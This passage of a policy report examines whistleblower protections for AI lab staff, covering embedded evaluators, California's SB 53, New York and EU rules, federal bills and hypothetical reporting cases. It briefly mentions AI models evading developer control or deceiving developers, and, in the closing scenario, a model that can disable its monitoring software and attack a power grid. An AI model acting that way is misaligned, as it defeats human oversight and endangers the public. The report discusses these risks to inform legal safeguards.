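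METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI lab in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the Hugging Face incident, but could not question the model involved or directly access some of the relevant data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting evaluators on a continuing basis, and Altman has also committed OpenAI to hosting them.

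Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme to assess how labs manage the risks of AI they use internally, not to collect complaints. But they suggest that evaluators could interview staff, send questionnaires, attend meetings and join messaging channels. An engineer who answers an interview question doesn't have to decide to become a whistleblower. If the evaluators talk to everyone on a team and read its logs, a manager who dislikes their findings can't easily tell who supplied the information.

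Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment mainly because AI changes so quickly, but it would also help to hide which staff had complained, as random audits do in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. An evaluator who arrived only after a complaint would draw attention to whoever might have made it.

They also recommend that a named senior employee be responsible for the company's response to problems the evaluators find. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, as a last resort, to a government body. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would tell readers if the removals affected their conclusions. None of the five labs' internal channels gives staff a comparable public account of what happened to a concern.

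Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies might supervise evaluators' work to protect trade secrets, but staff would probably say less if a company representative sat in on interviews. Ganz and Koch note that confidentiality agreements can also stop evaluators from taking an ignored concern to the board, a regulator or the public.

The scheme would also cover only some kinds of concern. Charnock and colleagues propose, at a minimum, a review of how the lab monitors its AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. An employee who knew that executives had misled investors would have to report it another way.

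Staff would also have to trust that talking to evaluators was safe. After Korbak's dismissal, his former colleagues at OpenAI may want written permission before they answer an evaluator's questions. The lab could give this permission in its agreement with the evaluators by stating what staff may discuss and promising not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

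## Laws that protect AI company staff

Staff who are fired for talking to evaluators need legal protection because a lab can break its promise not to punish them. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The United States has state laws and separate federal laws for particular industries, such as railways. California passed a law with specific protections for AI staff in September 2025, and Congress is considering others.

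### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

It isn't always clear which companies are frontier developers, because developers don't always publish how much computing power they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. METR (2026) also includes Google and Anthropic.

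California's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, but only for a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to injury or loss of property. The courts may have to decide who counts as a covered employee. LawAI points out that a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team.

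A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

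- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large the damage. It also excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity.

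The threshold depends on the size of the possible disaster, not on the expected harm. A flaw certain to kill 40 people falls below it, but a flaw with a 1% chance of killing 2,000, an average of 20 deaths, could be above it if a court considered a 1% chance material. The risks of AI are new and hard to quantify, which LawAI expects to deter people from reporting.

Reporting a violation of SB 53 avoids this problem, because the employee doesn't have to predict a disaster. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and they must not make materially false statements about those risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

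Suppose a company's framework says that it monitors every model during testing, and an engineer knows that it doesn't. Before SB 53, he might have been reporting only a broken promise. Now he is reporting a violation of state law, and he is protected even if he isn't a covered employee. However, staff have fewer such violations to report if the company promises less in its framework.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention journalists or private evaluators, so it would not protect a researcher for sharing information with METR. Such sharing was an issue in OpenAI's dismissals. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

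### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

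These duties address two of the faults in the case histories: Boeing's lack of feedback to staff and the long board papers that buried Wells Fargo's warnings.

SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process and does not specify who should run the channel. LawAI notes that the recipient could be the company's own lawyers or an executive whom a report might accuse. The company is also free to try to identify an anonymous reporter, which is easier if only covered employees can use the channel, because there are fewer people to suspect.

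Someone needs only an honest belief to report anonymously through the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. If the company discovers who made a report and punishes that person, a court could reject their retaliation claim because the concern was sincere but unreasonable.

An employee who sues must show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher a month after she reports a danger, and says that she broke a confidentiality rule. If she shows that her report probably played some part, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her for the breach alone, not just that she broke the rule. It could do so by pointing to colleagues it dismissed for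 the same breach, for example. This makes it harder for a company to enforce a rule only against its critics.

A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding, it has to consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. An early order is valuable because a researcher who waits years for a verdict may have to leave the field in the meantime.

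According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 10 minutes. The employee's lawsuit is the greater deterrent because she can claim damages and legal costs.

SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The ban applies as soon as the company makes the agreement, so employees don't have to break the agreement and risk a lawsuit before the ban takes effect. But the ban does not stop a company from asking staff to promise not to criticise it in public.

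### Critics and defenders

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protections to staff with safety responsibilities. Successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) change "an employee" to "a covered employee". The same amendments widened the internal reporting channel from false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk to any violation of the Act. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that narrowing the bill, which also included dropping independent audits, was meant to address opponents' concerns.

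Whistleblower and privacy groups that had supported the early drafts were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. The newspaper disputes the claim by the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that protecting warnings about lawful but unsafe practices was new. Federal laws already protect such warnings in aviation, rail and car safety, and cover contractors too.

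Covered employees can report a danger before anybody has suffered harm, because the section on what staff may report refers to a danger resulting from a foreseeable risk. Staff can also report that a company has broken its own framework before this hurts anybody. The Public Press is therefore wrong to say that most of the protection applies only after somebody has suffered harm. It relies on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require harm, but the law uses that definition to help determine who counts as a covered employee and what the company must report to the state.

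Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He told the newspaper that protecting too many people would mean more of them might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the labs had legitimate worries about trade secrets. In the laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, employees did make false reports when protection was easy to get. The argument about trade secrets is weaker, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not to the public, and California's public records law exempts employee reports to the state.

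LawAI offers a better argument for the restriction, which is that people who work on safety are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk. But an engineer elsewhere in the company may be the only person who knows that a test failed. Requiring reasonable cause already screens out uninformed reports without excluding that engineer.

Other supporters value parts of SB 53 that its critics tend to overlook. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law overall but credits its requirements for a secure channel and for notices telling staff their rights. AIWI found that many lab staff did not know or understand their company's system, which makes these requirements useful. Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 may matter most because it forces California's government to acquire AI expertise, without which officials can do little with a technical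 report.

It is not yet clear how well SB 53 works. No lawsuit or penalty under its whistleblower sections is publicly known. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports every year. The first total will probably be small, and it will exclude reports that stayed inside the company. A low total, or even zero, would not show that the labs are behaving well.

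California may soon expand SB 53. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, a limit on AI that improves itself and emergency powers to shut down AI systems. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), a summary of the proposals, does not mention new protections for staff.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

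New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The institute, a think tank that generally favours limited regulation, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in many ways, but the state relies on its general whistleblower law to protect AI staff. That law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and has no threshold of 50 victims. According to LawAI, it can apply to significant harm to one person, and it protects contractors as well as employees. New York therefore protects more people and more kinds of warning than California does, but its law is of limited use to staff in San Francisco.

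Illinois's law is closer to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written before the governor signed the Illinois bill, says the bill requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel. Illinois also requires outside audits, which California's legislators dropped.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, former workers, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. By contrast, LawAI points out that California's SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's spouse, although in many couples in the San Francisco area, both partners work in AI.

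The directive also protects employees who disclose information to the public, including through the press, if internal and official reports have led to no appropriate action or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. No American law or bill described here offers this protection.

The directive covers breaches of EU law rather than danger in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who believes that a company has ignored such a risk can report this as a breach.

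The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone with relevant information can use it anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch suggest that American staff might take their concerns there if their own government lacks the expertise to assess them. But European law would do little to protect a researcher whose employer dismissed her in California.

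### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

The main proposals in Congress would apply a standard like New York's nationwide. Their standard comes from the law that protects federal government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court explained what makes a danger specific and substantial. A danger is more specific if harm is likely and could happen soon, and less specific if harm would occur only in improbable circumstances or in the distant future. It is more substantial the worse the consequences would be.

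This standard suits an engineer who knows that a released chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a medicine better than a researcher who fears that a future model might deceive its developers, because the researcher can't say when or how the deception would cause harm. It is much broader than California's standard for moderate dangers, but it doesn't guarantee protection to staff who report speculative ones, even when the possible harm is enormous.

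SB 53 uses almost the same words, "specific and substantial danger", but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. A model that could seriously injure 10 people might therefore meet New York's standard but would not meet California's.

### Three federal proposals

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, or violations of federal law connected with AI. It would cover current employees, former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress.

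Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its definition of the reportable problem as a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new warning label. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

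The bill uses the same "contributing factor" test as SB 53. Employees who win their cases could get their jobs back, along with damages and twice their lost pay. Employees would have up to six years to complain, and in some cases longer, compared with 180 days under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies could not force disputes into private arbitration.

Gitau and colleagues worry that courts may not count equity as lost pay. If an engineer earned $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and a court doubled only the cash half, she would receive $557,000 for each year out of work, which would make up for the missing equity. Doubling would not help if the company cancelled shares she had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million this way when he left OpenAI, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let employees recover vested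 equity, but the bill has no explicit provision for this.

The bill also makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against protected reports, but it doesn't ban companies from writing such agreements. An employee who doesn't know that an agreement is unenforceable may obey it. SEC Rule 21F-17 addresses this problem by banning any action to impede someone from reporting a securities violation, even if nobody is silenced. One case under the rule led to an $18 million penalty. Unlike the federal bill, California's SB 53 has a similar ban, which protects covered employees.

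In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, the amendment has a better chance than a separate bill would. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Its contents were still in dispute on 12 November, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a fight over an unrelated measure. The whistleblower protections will become law this way only if the final text includes them.

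The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but not those who warn of dangers that break no law. It also would not require companies to provide an anonymous channel. The omission is surprising because Obernolte also introduced the House version of Grassley's broader bill, as LawAI notes.

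The draft could also weaken the protection that California staff have now. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53 more than most state laws. General whistleblower laws, such as New York's, would still apply. If the ban extended to SB 53's whistleblower sections, a safety researcher in California could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and the draft would not replace that right.

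None of these proposals protects the staff of outside evaluators from retaliation by a lab. If an evaluator finds that a lab has misrepresented test results, the lab can end the evaluator's access without dismissing anybody. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone given access to a company's private AI system under a written agreement. Such protection matters more as labs begin to host evaluators in their offices.

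Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* questions whether Congress should rely on whistleblowers instead of regulating AI directly. Surveys of people in other workplaces who saw misconduct but did not report it support this doubt. But SB 53 shows that regulation and whistleblowing can reinforce each other, because every safety duty in a law gives staff another kind of violation they can safely report.

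### When a lab lists its shares

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects its staff when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Act also requires the company to have a channel for complaints about accounting. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta already had these protections because Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, were already listed.

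These rules cover danger only when it relates to what a company tells investors. Suppose a lab states in its annual report that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. An engineer who knows the lab skipped the tests may reasonably believe it is defrauding shareholders, if the claim is important enough to affect their decisions. If the lab instead warns investors that its models might cause a disaster and that its tests might miss the problem, the same danger may involve no fraud.

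The Dodd-Frank Act also offers cash rewards for information about securities violations at private companies, so a public listing matters less for these rewards. However, a listed company makes many more statements to investors that could turn out to be false. A lab's staff may also find it easier to interest the SEC in a misleading annual report than to find an agency responsible for catastrophic AI risks. According to LawAI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over those risks.

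In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. A contractor's employee who tests models for a listed lab might therefore have protection for reporting fraud, but not for reporting a danger.

The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a dismissed employee could not sue under it. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Published accounts of these commitments do not include reporting channels or a ban on retaliation. Standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and could add a reporting channel.

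### Three people with a concern

Suppose three people work on models for the same large frontier developer in California. A safety researcher finds that a new model can disable the software that monitors it, and fears that the model could attack a power grid without human direction. An engineer finds that a health chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses, which might seriously injure a dozen people. An independent contractor, hired for three months to test the new model, finds the same flaw as the researcher.

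The table shows who would have protection for reporting to a government body. For New York and the EU, it assumes the three work there instead.

| | Safety researcher | Engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Only if the company broke a law | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU directive | If it breaches EU law | If it breaches EU law | If it breaches EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if the company responded badly | Yes, if the company responded badly | Yes, if the company responded badly |
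| Great American AI Act (draft) | Only if it breaks a federal AI law | Only if it breaks a federal AI law | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, if listed | Only for fraud | Only for fraud | Doubtful, and only for fraud |

The "yes" entries are right only if a court finds each person's belief reasonable and, in New York and under the federal bill, finds the danger specific enough. The engineer may have an easier time than the researcher showing a specific danger, because people are already using his chatbot, while the attack on the power grid that she fears might never happen.

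In California, safety researchers have the strongest protection. They can report concerns to the Attorney General or through their company's anonymous channel, and the company must tell them each month what it is doing in response. They lose this protection if they post their findings online or send them to an outside safety group, even if the company has ignored their concerns for a year.

The engineer has a much harder decision. His concern involves too few people to count as catastrophic, and designing a chatbot may not make him a covered employee. He would need to find a law the company had broken, such as a consumer protection rule. Most engineers would have to ask a lawyer, and saying nothing would be safest until they got an answer. Yet problems like his are probably more common than models that can attack a power grid, and easier for the company to fix.

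The contractor knows as much as the safety researcher but has no protection under SB 53 unless a court decides that she is really an employee. She could tell the researcher about the flaw and let the researcher report it. This might even work better, because managers tend to find second-hand reports more credible. But if the company found out that the contractor had discovered the flaw, it could still decline to renew her contract.
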